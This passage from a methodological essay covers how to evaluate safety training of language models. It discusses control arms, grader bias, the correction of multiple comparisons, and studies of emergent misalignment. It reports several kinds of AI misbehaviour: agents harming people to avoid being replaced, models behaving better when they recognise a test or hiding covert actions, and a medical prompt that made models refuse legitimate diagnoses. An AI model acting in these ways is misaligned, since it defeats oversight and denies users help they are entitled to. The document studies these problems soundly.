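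A model with both the special documents and the quarantine prompt was less misaligned than a model with neither, by 31.5 points on questions like those in the risky advice data and by 20.25 points on broader tests. A model with only the prompt didn't improve, so the prompt alone can't explain the result.

O'Brien and colleagues next changed what the documents said about the mode. In one version, the AI relates every request to baking while in quarantine mode. In another, it brings up the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third, the mode changes nothing and the AI always behaves well. None of these documents describe misconduct, yet they lowered misalignment by an average of 9.33 points on the similar questions, about 30% of the main intervention's effect, and 13.33 points on the broader tests, about two thirds of its effect. Perhaps the baking and bridge documents teach the model that this token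 switches behaviour on and off, whatever the behaviour is.

The proportions were different in other experiments. When the model learned risky advice through reinforcement learning, documents about several kinds of misconduct contained the misalignment, but harmless versions of the documents did not. In a model with 550 billion parameters, harmless documents did about as well as harmful ones. The error bars come from five versions of the risky advice data, so they don't show how much results would vary between midtraining runs. A team that ran only one of these experiments could have concluded that the documents' content was essential, that it was irrelevant, or that it accounted for a third of the effect, depending on which experiment they ran.

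### Effects that follow the content

The best evidence for a content-specific effect comes from a study with no neutral arm. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of a Llama model on documents about different specifications, written accounts of how a model should behave. Both specifications endorsed the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a belief in affordable goods and the other by a fondness for America. They then fine-tuned both models identically on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second agreed more with pro-American political opinions.

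Extra training, the document format or greater attention to values in general would have affected both models in much the same way, so none of these can explain why the models moved in different directions, each towards its own specification. The pattern held on average over four seeds. However, the result concerns harmless preferences, and it shows that content can matter but does not show how much of a safety improvement content accounts for.

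In a more realistic test, an AI agent finds out that it may be replaced and can harm people to prevent this. Midtraining on a specification about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning, reduced the rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the specification documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The comparison shows that the documents add to the effect of fine-tuning. A control with midtraining on unrelated documents would be needed to show how much of that added effect comes from the specification's content.

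Li, Wichers and colleagues controlled for length when they compared specifications. They expanded five rules into two equally long versions, one that explained the reasons for each rule and one that added detailed sub-rules. The training data for all versions had the same number of tokens. Both longer versions reduced harmful conduct, so explanations were not the only addition that helped. But in Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced the rate at which the model twisted its own safety policies to justify harm from 20% to 2%, while sub-rules reduced it only to 12%, a difference that the extra length can't explain.

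### When control training helps, harms or does nothing

Whether control training helps or hurts seems to depend largely on what the starting model lacks. Base models that have never learned to answer questions improve with almost any instruction data, and a test of values partly measures this improvement. A model recently damaged by harmful fine-tuning can recover when trained on correct answers on many subjects. In both cases, control training supplies something the model lacked, which safety examples would also supply.

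Control training tends to do harm when the model already refuses dangerous requests and the data shows an assistant that always helps. This would explain Lowet and Kurzeja's result and the weaker refusals that Fraser and colleagues found after neutral fine-tuning. It doesn't explain why training on correct advice made one model more vulnerable to later harmful fine-tuning, so the order of training must matter too.

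In the clearest cases of a control that does almost nothing, Domingues and colleagues' models hardly changed after training on good answers to the same prompts. Those answers were probably close to what the models would have written anyway. Baines and colleagues' unrelated documents may also have had almost no effect, but we can't tell from their study because every model in the main comparison had some midtraining.

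These explanations were devised after the fact for a handful of studies that differ in model, data and test at the same time. They suggest that, because the team's model is already a trained assistant, neutral dialogues could well raise its failure rate on prompts that call for a refusal, but might lower it on prompts where the model fails by misunderstanding the situation. The team should therefore report the control's results separately for these two types of prompt, and include harmless requests to check whether a change in failures reflects a change in willingness to comply.

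## Can the grader or the test setting produce the apparent gain?

Even with a well-matched control arm, a comparison can go wrong if the grader makes different mistakes on the two models' responses. Suppose both models in the example really fail on 20% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of the failures in either arm. It also wrongly flags 10% of the untrained model's safe responses but only 2% of the trained model's, because training made them more polite. The observed failure rates are then

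untrained: 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26%

trained: 0.90 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%

Training appears to have lowered the failure rate by 6.4 points, although it changed only the tone. Adding prompts doesn't remove this false gain and makes it more likely to be statistically significant. With 40 prompts per arm, the team would usually find no significant difference, but with about 670 it would have an 80% chance of finding one.

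### Errors that differ between arms

Researchers usually justify an automatic grader with a single figure for its overall accuracy. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows why this isn't enough. In each arm, the grader's bias is

(false-positive rate × share of safe responses) − (miss rate × share of unsafe responses)

and the error in the comparison is the difference between the two arms' biases. In the example, the biases are 8 − 2 = 6 points and 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 points, which gives the false gain of 6.4.

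If the grader's error rates are the same in both arms, they shrink a real effect but can't create one. The observed effect is then the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the share of failures the grader catches and specificity is the share of safe responses it passes. With both at 90%, a true fall of 15 points in the failure rate looks like a fall of 12. Unequal error rates can reverse a small effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a grader that is three points less likely to recognise a good answer from the treated model. If 65% of that model's answers are good, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

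Crayton found a similar distortion in real data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and the grader counted unsupported claims about them. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. On 300 matched cases, a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the grader's count of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral message. The rise was only 2.3 points when measured with a second language model, used as the reference, and the same with a third. No human labelled these responses, so the study can't establish which grader is right. The differences between the false-positive rates were not statistically significant, with only 48 responses per condition.

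Safety training often changes the style of a model's responses, and language-model graders are sensitive to style. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that superficial features of a response affect safety graders' judgments, and that the graders that agree most with humans aren't necessarily the least affected. Using a carefully chosen panel of graders reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

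### Correcting the failure rates by hand

If people label a sample of responses, the team can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology:

corrected failure rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the untrained model, this gives (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%. For the trained model, it gives (19.6% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 20%, so the false gain disappears.

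The team needs a labelled sample from each arm. If it measured the error rates only on the untrained model and used them for both arms, the trained model's corrected rate would be (19.6% − 10%) / 80% = 12%, and the false gain would grow to 8 points. Lee and colleagues point out that reusing error rates is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is actually correct. This assumption is hard to make when an intervention changes how the model writes.

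*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting for grader error made the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an automatic grader scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the grader was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers and the formula's denominator was therefore close to zero. PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, got the direction right but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points.

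Correction also costs precision, because the error rates are themselves estimates. For a single corrected rate, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed failure rate on n responses, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-positive rate estimated from m₀ safe responses, and s is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ unsafe ones. If the team hand-labels 100 extra responses per arm and we ignore pairing, correction raises the standard error of the difference from 9.4 to 12.0 points.

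The team could instead have people grade all 80 test responses, which takes less work than labelling 200 extra ones and gives a standard error of 8.9 points. Correction is more useful when the grader scores thousands of responses. With 100 human labels per arm and an unlimited number of machine-graded responses, the standard error would be 4.3 points, compared with 5.7 from the human labels alone.

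### A clinical prompt judged by two graders

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical chatbots from giving definite answers without enough information. The prompt told the model to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) each answered 300 case variants under both this prompt and a standard one, for a total of 1,200 pairs of answers.

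The primary grader, the small model GPT-5.4-nano, labelled 49.3% of responses unsafe under the standard prompt and 24.7% under the new prompt, a fall of 24.7 points (21.8 to 27.7). Of the pairs, 348 improved and 52 worsened. When a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same pairs, the fall was only 13.1 points. Across all the responses that both graders scored, GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet 5 labelled safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

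The primary grader might simply have been rewarding headings such as "EVIDENCE MISSING". To check this, Afrasyab added two control prompts with the same headings and tested all four prompts on a subset of 480 cases per arm:

| Prompt | Headings | Instruction | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral | Yes | Say whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
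| Evidence-sufficiency | Yes | Avoid a definite answer if it isn't | 22.9% |
| Forced commitment | Yes | Give a definite answer | 79.8% |

Unsafe rates ranged from 23% to 80% with the same headings, so the headings alone can't explain the result. The neutral prompt accounted for 9.0 points of the fall, and the instruction to hold back accounted for another 14.8. But the same grader scored every arm, and Afrasyab acknowledges that grading errors that vary with the prompt could distort this split.

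Three physicians also rated samples of responses without knowing the model, the prompt or the graders' labels. In a sample of 120 balanced across models and conditions, they rated 6.7% unsafe, while the primary grader flagged 44%. In another sample, the grader flagged all six responses that most of the physicians rated unsafe, but passed only 55% of the safe ones. With so few unsafe responses, the true fall in their rate was probably much smaller than 24.7 points, even if the new prompt prevented every one. If so, much of the measured gain must come from responses that the grader flagged as overconfident but physicians considered acceptable.

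The prompt also made the models less helpful. On 330 pairs with complete information, where a correct diagnosis was possible, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% and refusals to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 2 points, but Gemini's fell from 75% to 17%. The safety score couldn't show this loss because every refusal to diagnose counts as safe. A single automatic grader also scored the diagnoses, and no physicians checked its scores, so the exact losses are provisional.

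### When the grader misreads a response

A grader can also mistake a loss of ability for a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. After they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, its harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, as measured by Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content. But the Qwen model had learned to reply with a single letter, and often did so even to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

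Such errors can make a safety intervention look better than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning moves a model away from its safety training, reduced the same model's harm rate by 44 points, to 4.5%. It also made the responses more coherent, so part of that drop may have come from Llama Guard making fewer errors on coherent text.

The choice of grader affected the results even when responses were coherent enough to judge. For a small Llama model trained on general instructions, harmfulness as scored by Llama Guard decreased over five passes through the data, while compliance with harmful requests as scored by a second grader increased. The two graders measure different things, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous information. The choice of benchmark also affected the results. After training on school mathematics, a larger Llama model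 looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

### Blind grading and random order

Graders should not know which arm a response comes from. The team can give each response a random number, remove system prompts and file names, and shuffle all the arms into one batch. A human grader's standards may drift over several hours, and if the untrained model's responses always came first, this drift would look like an effect of training. Random order spreads it across the arms. Fatigue isn't a concern when a language model grades each response in a separate call, but the team should still use the same model version and instructions for every arm.

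When a grader compares two responses side by side, their order can influence the choice. The team can show each pair in both orders, or at least randomise which response comes first.

Blinded graders can still recognize an arm by its style. If every response from the trained model opens with the same considerate phrase, they will soon work out which arm it belongs to. As in drug trials, the team can ask graders to guess the arm and see how often they are right. It can also include some responses twice to check that graders rate them consistently. Human graders need these checks too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a second sample because the physician marked 87.8% of responses unsafe, up from 5.8% in the first sample. The physician's explanations were almost identical for 79 of the 90 responses.

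### Models that recognise tests

Even with a perfect grader, the results would be misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Safety training could make the model recognise tests more often, particularly if the training examples resemble the test scenarios. The failure rate would then fall in the test but not in ordinary use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this problem in models trained to avoid covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. They edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested. The scenario stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the edit. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report that such edits changed the rate of covert actions. They also cite later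 work on open models in which similar edits had small effects at most, so the problem may depend on the model.

This method works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and many models don't. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been tested, the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A fall in spontaneous mentions therefore doesn't show that models recognize tests less often.

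Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from a model's internal activations when it recognises a test without saying so. They trained a Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of activation-reading methods they tried reliably predicted the sign, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

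Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's internal signal that a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed two Olmo models through training. Both already distinguished test prompts from real conversations to some extent after pretraining, and did so better after their first fine-tuning as assistants. Later training stages changed this little. Across six models, the strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The team's model is already an assistant, so further fine-tuning alone may not make it much better at recognizing tests. Safety examples that look like tests still could, and a control trained on neutral dialogues wouldn't reproduce that effect.

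The team can compare how often the model in each arm mentions being tested and how well it identifies tests when asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses both measures and includes transcripts from real deployment for comparison. This comparison is necessary because models also raise the possibility of a test in ordinary use. Donnelly and colleagues' original Qwen model did so in 9.5% of real user conversations.

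*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that different measures of whether a model recognises a test hardly agree, and recommends rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use. If the team's training lowers failures by 15 points on the original prompts and 5 on the rewritten ones, most of the original gain may depend on the test setting. However, with forty prompts in each style, each gain has a standard error of about 7.6 points. If the gains are independent, the 10-point gap between them has a standard error of about 10.7 points, so forty prompts per style are too few to establish that the gap is real. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that the model was acting strategically. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that test results alone can't distinguish strategic behaviour from overfitting to test-like prompts.

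### Prompts that resemble the training data

A model can also pass a test because the prompts lack the cue that sets off its bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three looked successful on standard questions but failed to some degree on prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

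In one experiment, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

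Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked much better, removing most of the misalignment even when the Python prompt was present. With that prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which was still more than without it.

Some of the experiments had informative controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class. Models trained on secure code almost never did under the same wording, with seven seeds in each group. But the effect was close to zero in GPT-4o. The controls for inoculation prompting were weaker. Inoculated models misbehaved even under harmless system prompts, such as one asking for honesty, while models trained on secure code did not. But the secure-code models were trained without an inoculation prompt, so the two groups differed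 in both training code and training prompt.

If the team knows what kind of training data made its model misbehave, it should include test prompts with the same subject or format and give them to every arm.

### Answer format

The format of the answers can change a safety score by more than many interventions do. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave five leading models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

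| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (safe answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ, a test of social bias (safe answers) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
| TruthfulQA (safe answers) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Factual recall about AI (correct answers) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU, a knowledge test (correct answers) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

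The last two tests served as controls. If graders were more lenient with open-ended answers, scores on these tests should have risen too. They didn't, which is good evidence against general leniency, but a grader could still be lenient about bias in particular, for example by passing vague answers that avoid the question.

The experiment began as a study of scaffolds, the software that organises several model calls into one system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that on average 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls and 68.6% with a scaffold that splits each task into parts. However, the scaffold was deleting the answer options from nearly all the questions it passed on. When the researcher compared results within one format, the scaffold's effect disappeared. A bug in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers had also produced a false gap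 of 48 points, and the scores looked normal until somebody read the raw responses.

Using the same format in every arm removes part of this problem. Training on long written answers could still affect open-ended tests more than multiple-choice ones, and fine-tuning can change the format a model uses, as the Qwen model's single-letter replies show. Format also affects power. If an intervention halved the unsafe answers on BBQ, detecting this would take about 240 questions per arm in multiple-choice form. It would take more than 5,800 in open-ended form, because the models already give safe answers almost every time in that format.

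## How should many outcomes be tested together?

Most safety evaluations measure more than one outcome. Suppose the team's graders score responses to the same 40 prompts on twelve outcomes, including deception, flattery and needless refusals. If training changed nothing, a test at the 5% level would have a 5% chance of a false positive on each outcome. If the twelve outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

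About half of all false positives look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false improvement is 26%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) uses the same calculation, which gives 22% for ten independent outcomes. The risk is lower when outcomes are correlated. If every pair of the team's twelve test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive in either direction would be about 32% instead of 46%.

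### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the twelve p-values are 0.002, 0.006, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and seven above 0.05. The overall failure rate is one of those seven, with an exact p-value of 0.11. Without correction, the team would declare five significant results and might write its abstract about them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so only 0.002 passes. However strongly the outcomes are correlated, the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, which is at most 12 × 0.05/12, or 5%.

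Holm's method relaxes the threshold step by step. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares only the results before it significant. Here 0.002 passes, but 0.006 is above 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, so the team again declares one result significant.

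Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni. Suppose training affects two outcomes and has no effect on the other ten. When the team first reaches one of those ten, at most two p-values have already passed, so the threshold is at most 0.05/10. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the ten p-values to be at or below 0.05/10, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method always gives at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, and sometimes more. If the second p-value had been 0.0044, it would have passed with Holm but not with Bonferroni.

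In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the team compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/12, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant. Here the third p-value, 0.012, is just below its threshold of 0.0125, and no larger one passes, so the team declares three results significant. If the second p-value had been 0.010, above its threshold of 0.0083, the team would still have declared that result significant because the third one passed.

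| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.006 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 0.030 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 0.045 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| Results declared | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. They suit a claim that has to be right by itself, such as "this training reduces deception". The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It suits a list of outcomes to investigate further, where one wrong entry in twenty does little harm. A 5% limit applies to the average over many experiments, so it doesn't mean that each significant result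 has a 95% chance of being real. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

Researchers can use both Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) bases its conclusions on Holm's method and uses Benjamini–Hochberg only to check whether those conclusions depend on the stricter correction.

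### Which tests count

A correction depends on how many tests the team includes in the family. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) usefully defines a family as the tests from which the researchers could have picked the best result. The study corrects across several interventions compared with the same baseline, but not for its main comparison, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

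The family of tests corrected together includes tests that the paper never discusses. When Chandrahas ranked nine language models, he highlighted the eight gaps between adjacent models but corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after this correction.

Splitting tests into smaller families weakens the protection against false positives. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) treats each outcome as its own family and corrects across its seven models. This supports claims about which models improved on a given outcome, but it doesn't correct for picking the best outcome. If the team split its twelve outcomes into three families of four, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive could reach about 14%.

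### What correction costs on 40 prompts

In the earlier example, training truly improves 20% of prompts and worsens 5%. With 40 prompts, using the 0.0042 threshold lowers the power of the mid-p McNemar test from 47% to 14% and that of the exact McNemar test from 36% to 9%. To reach 80% power, the team would need about 150 prompts instead of 85.

The required number of prompts grows much more slowly than the number of tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by about 2.11. By the same formula, a correction for 12 comparisons multiplies it by 1.75. These increases are manageable for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but not for a team that has to write each scenario by hand.

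A small suite may also be unable to produce a low enough p-value. For the exact McNemar test to reach 0.0042, at least nine prompts have to change, all in the same direction. If the team allows for related prompts by swapping the labels of whole scenario families, its eight families give 256 combinations, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. No result could then pass a Bonferroni or Holm correction for twelve outcomes.

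The team should calculate power at the corrected threshold before running the evaluation. The study of label variation does this and draws conclusions only from tests with at least 80% power. A team that did the same calculation would probably decide to test fewer outcomes.

### Using the correlation between outcomes

A response that flatters the user may also be deceptive, so twelve outcomes rarely give chance twelve separate opportunities. Arawjo makes a similar point about comparing several models on the same test items, where Bonferroni ignores the strong dependence between the comparisons. A permutation test based on the largest statistic takes this dependence into account:

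1. For each outcome, divide the average difference between the arms by its standard error. Note the size of each result, ignoring its sign.
2. Choose scenario families at random and swap the labels "trained" and "untrained" in them, for all twelve outcomes at once.
3. Recalculate all twelve statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, or for every possible combination of swaps.
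5. For each outcome, the corrected p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest statistic was at least as big as the one observed for that outcome.

Because the labels change for all outcomes together, the correlations between outcomes stay the same as in the real data. If all twelve outcomes measured the same thing, the largest statistic would behave like the statistic from a single test, and the correction would not reduce power. The result would be close to Bonferroni's if the outcomes were independent.

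The team can compare the corrected p-value directly with 0.05. With eight scenario families, it can be as low as 0.0078, so a large and consistent effect could be significant after all. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a linguistics paper, describes the same problem for language families with only a few members. Their p-values can't be small, which makes Holm's method too strict, so the paper uses a related permutation method based on the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic.

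### Testing fewer things

A team can avoid most of the loss of power from correcting for multiple tests by naming one primary outcome before it sees the results and testing that outcome at the full 5% threshold. It can then test the others in a fixed order, each at 5%, until one is not significant. This limits the family-wise error rate because the team can only make a false claim if the first outcome in the order that the intervention doesn't affect reaches significance by chance.

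The European medicines regulator (EMEA) accepts this method in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) if the researchers specify the order of the tests in the study protocol. They can't make confirmatory claims about the first outcome that misses significance or any outcome after it. If the team had named the overall failure rate as its primary outcome, the p-value of 0.11 would have ended the sequence at the first test. The result with a p-value of 0.002 would then be a reason to run another study rather than a confirmatory finding.

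The team also needs no correction if it requires success on every primary outcome, as with the earlier requirement to beat both the untrained and the control model. But if the tests of two outcomes each have 80% power, the chance of success on both can be as low as 60%.

A composite score combines several outcomes so that they need only one test. One example is Anthropic's average misalignment rate across three honeypot evaluations. Suppose training improves each of the twelve outcomes by two standard errors, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. An uncorrected test of one outcome has 52% power, while a test of the average has 92%. If training improves only three of the outcomes, the test of the average has 13% power. A composite can also hide a trade-off, for example if deception falls but needless refusals rise. The team should therefore choose the components and their weights in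 advance and publish each component's result.

Another option is partial pooling, which uses the hierarchical models described earlier for scenario families to pull the estimates for the twelve outcomes towards their average. Suppose the average improvement is 3 points, the true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 7.6 points. An estimated improvement of 20 points then shrinks to about 7. This corrects the exaggeration that comes from focusing on the largest result, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. It also makes sense only for outcomes expected to change in similar ways, and deception and needless refusals are not expected to do so.

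### Choices that nobody counts

The team may know that it measured twelve outcomes but lose track of its other decisions. If it saved five checkpoints of the trained model, tried two graders and considered three cut-offs for what counts as unsafe, it has 30 versions of each outcome and 360 possible tests.

Each of these choices can create an apparent effect. Suppose all five checkpoints have a true failure rate of 30%, the same as the untrained model's. On 40 prompts, the lowest of the five measured rates will be about 8 points below 30% on average if the checkpoints' errors are independent, or about 6 points below if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

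Dropping prompts can have an even larger effect. In the team's comparison, eight prompts improved and two worsened. If someone looked at the two that worsened, judged them badly worded and dropped them, the remaining 38 prompts would give an exact p-value of 0.008 instead of 0.11. The two prompts might be badly worded, but the team has to make that judgment without knowing how the models did on them.

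Testing subgroups separately creates more chances for a false positive. Training might appear to work only in the hospital scenarios, for example, or only on long prompts. In an example from EMEA, five subgroups each have a 2.5% chance of showing a false improvement, so the chance that at least one does is 12%.

EMEA sees no need to correct for analyses that check whether the primary result holds under different assumptions, because researchers don't use them to select the most favorable result. Afrasyab had specified GPT-5.4-nano as the primary grader for his study of clinical prompts, and also reported that the measured gain nearly halved with a second grader. If he had chosen between the graders after seeing both results, he could have published either figure as the effect of the prompt.

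### Preregistration and held-back prompts

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the results. The FDA advises researchers to specify all outcomes, time points, patient groups, doses and analyses in advance, along with the correction they will use for multiple tests. A useful plan for the team would name the primary outcome and its test, the order or family of the other outcomes, the grader and its instructions, the rules for choosing a checkpoint and excluding prompts, and the number of training runs.

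A dated plan is weaker evidence in AI research than in medicine. A drug trial takes months and involves a hospital, but a team can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, look at the results, and then write a plan that fits them. Test prompts that nobody has run yet protect better against this.

The team can divide its prompts into a development set and a held-back set. It makes all its choices on the development set, then runs the final model and its control once on the held-back set, with one primary outcome. This final test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many choices the team made earlier. The team should keep each scenario family within one set, because a checkpoint chosen for its results on one hospital scenario will probably also do well on another.

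Holding prompts back doesn't always give more power than correcting for multiple tests. Suppose the team has 80 prompts, and the effect is the same as in the power calculation above. If it tests all twelve outcomes on all 80 prompts with a Bonferroni correction, it has roughly 40% power to detect a given real effect. If it uses the first 40 prompts to choose one outcome and tests that outcome on the other 40, it has at most 47% power, and only if it chose the right outcome. The main advantage of holding prompts back is that it protects against choices the team can't list and so can't correct for.

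Results outside the plan can still be worth publishing if the team labels them as exploratory, so readers know that the results may have been selected and need a new test. In OpenAI's midtraining study, models trained on good and bad AI conduct differed noticeably on two chat tests, but in opposite directions, so a researcher could have supported either conclusion by reporting only one test.

### How two recent studies handled it

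Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, started from the observation that fine-tuning a model to sound warm can make it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They rewrote the training conversations so that users were blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calm. They compared training on these conversations with ordinary warmth training on four open models, using two measures of harm and two sources of conversations, for a total of 16 tests.

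One study corrected for testing four models on each measure by using a threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. After training on general chat data, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 36.0% to 26.7% for Mistral (p = 0.014) and from 51.7% to 42.3% for SmolLM3 (p = 0.022), so both missed the threshold. Both would have passed under Holm's method, which sets thresholds of 0.0167 and 0.025 for the second- and third-smallest p-values. The tests also treated the two arms as separate samples, although both had answered the same prompts. A paired test might have given smaller p-values.

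In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) did not correct for multiple comparisons. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and a simulated user then contradicted each answer. All six models then judged more reviews to be genuine, and the change was significant for five. Jittham gives these reasons for not correcting: the primary hypothesis was a single test on the pooled results, the comparisons for individual models were exploratory, and the paper reports effect sizes and confidence intervals throughout. He adds that the consistent pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

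Recalculating both studies' results from their published p-values shows how much depends on the method:

| Tests | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Yang: harmful requests, general chat data, 4 models | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheung and Yang: all 16 tests | 13 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Jittham: 6 models | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The eight results that Cheung and Yang declared significant by their own threshold also pass Holm's method across all 16 tests, and no others do. Cheung and Yang could therefore have limited the chance of any false positive across the whole set without losing a significant result.

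The correction didn't cover a choice made in a pilot, where Cheung and Yang trained Llama on ten sets of conversations representing different personality traits and picked the set that led to the fewest successful harmful requests. The main experiments reused Llama and the same requests. They acknowledge this circularity and rely on the other three models as their main evidence that the method generalises. On those models, only one of six results for harmful requests passed the corrected threshold, but four of six did on the second measure, which wasn't used in the pilot. They also saved five checkpoints per training run and give no rule for choosing among them.

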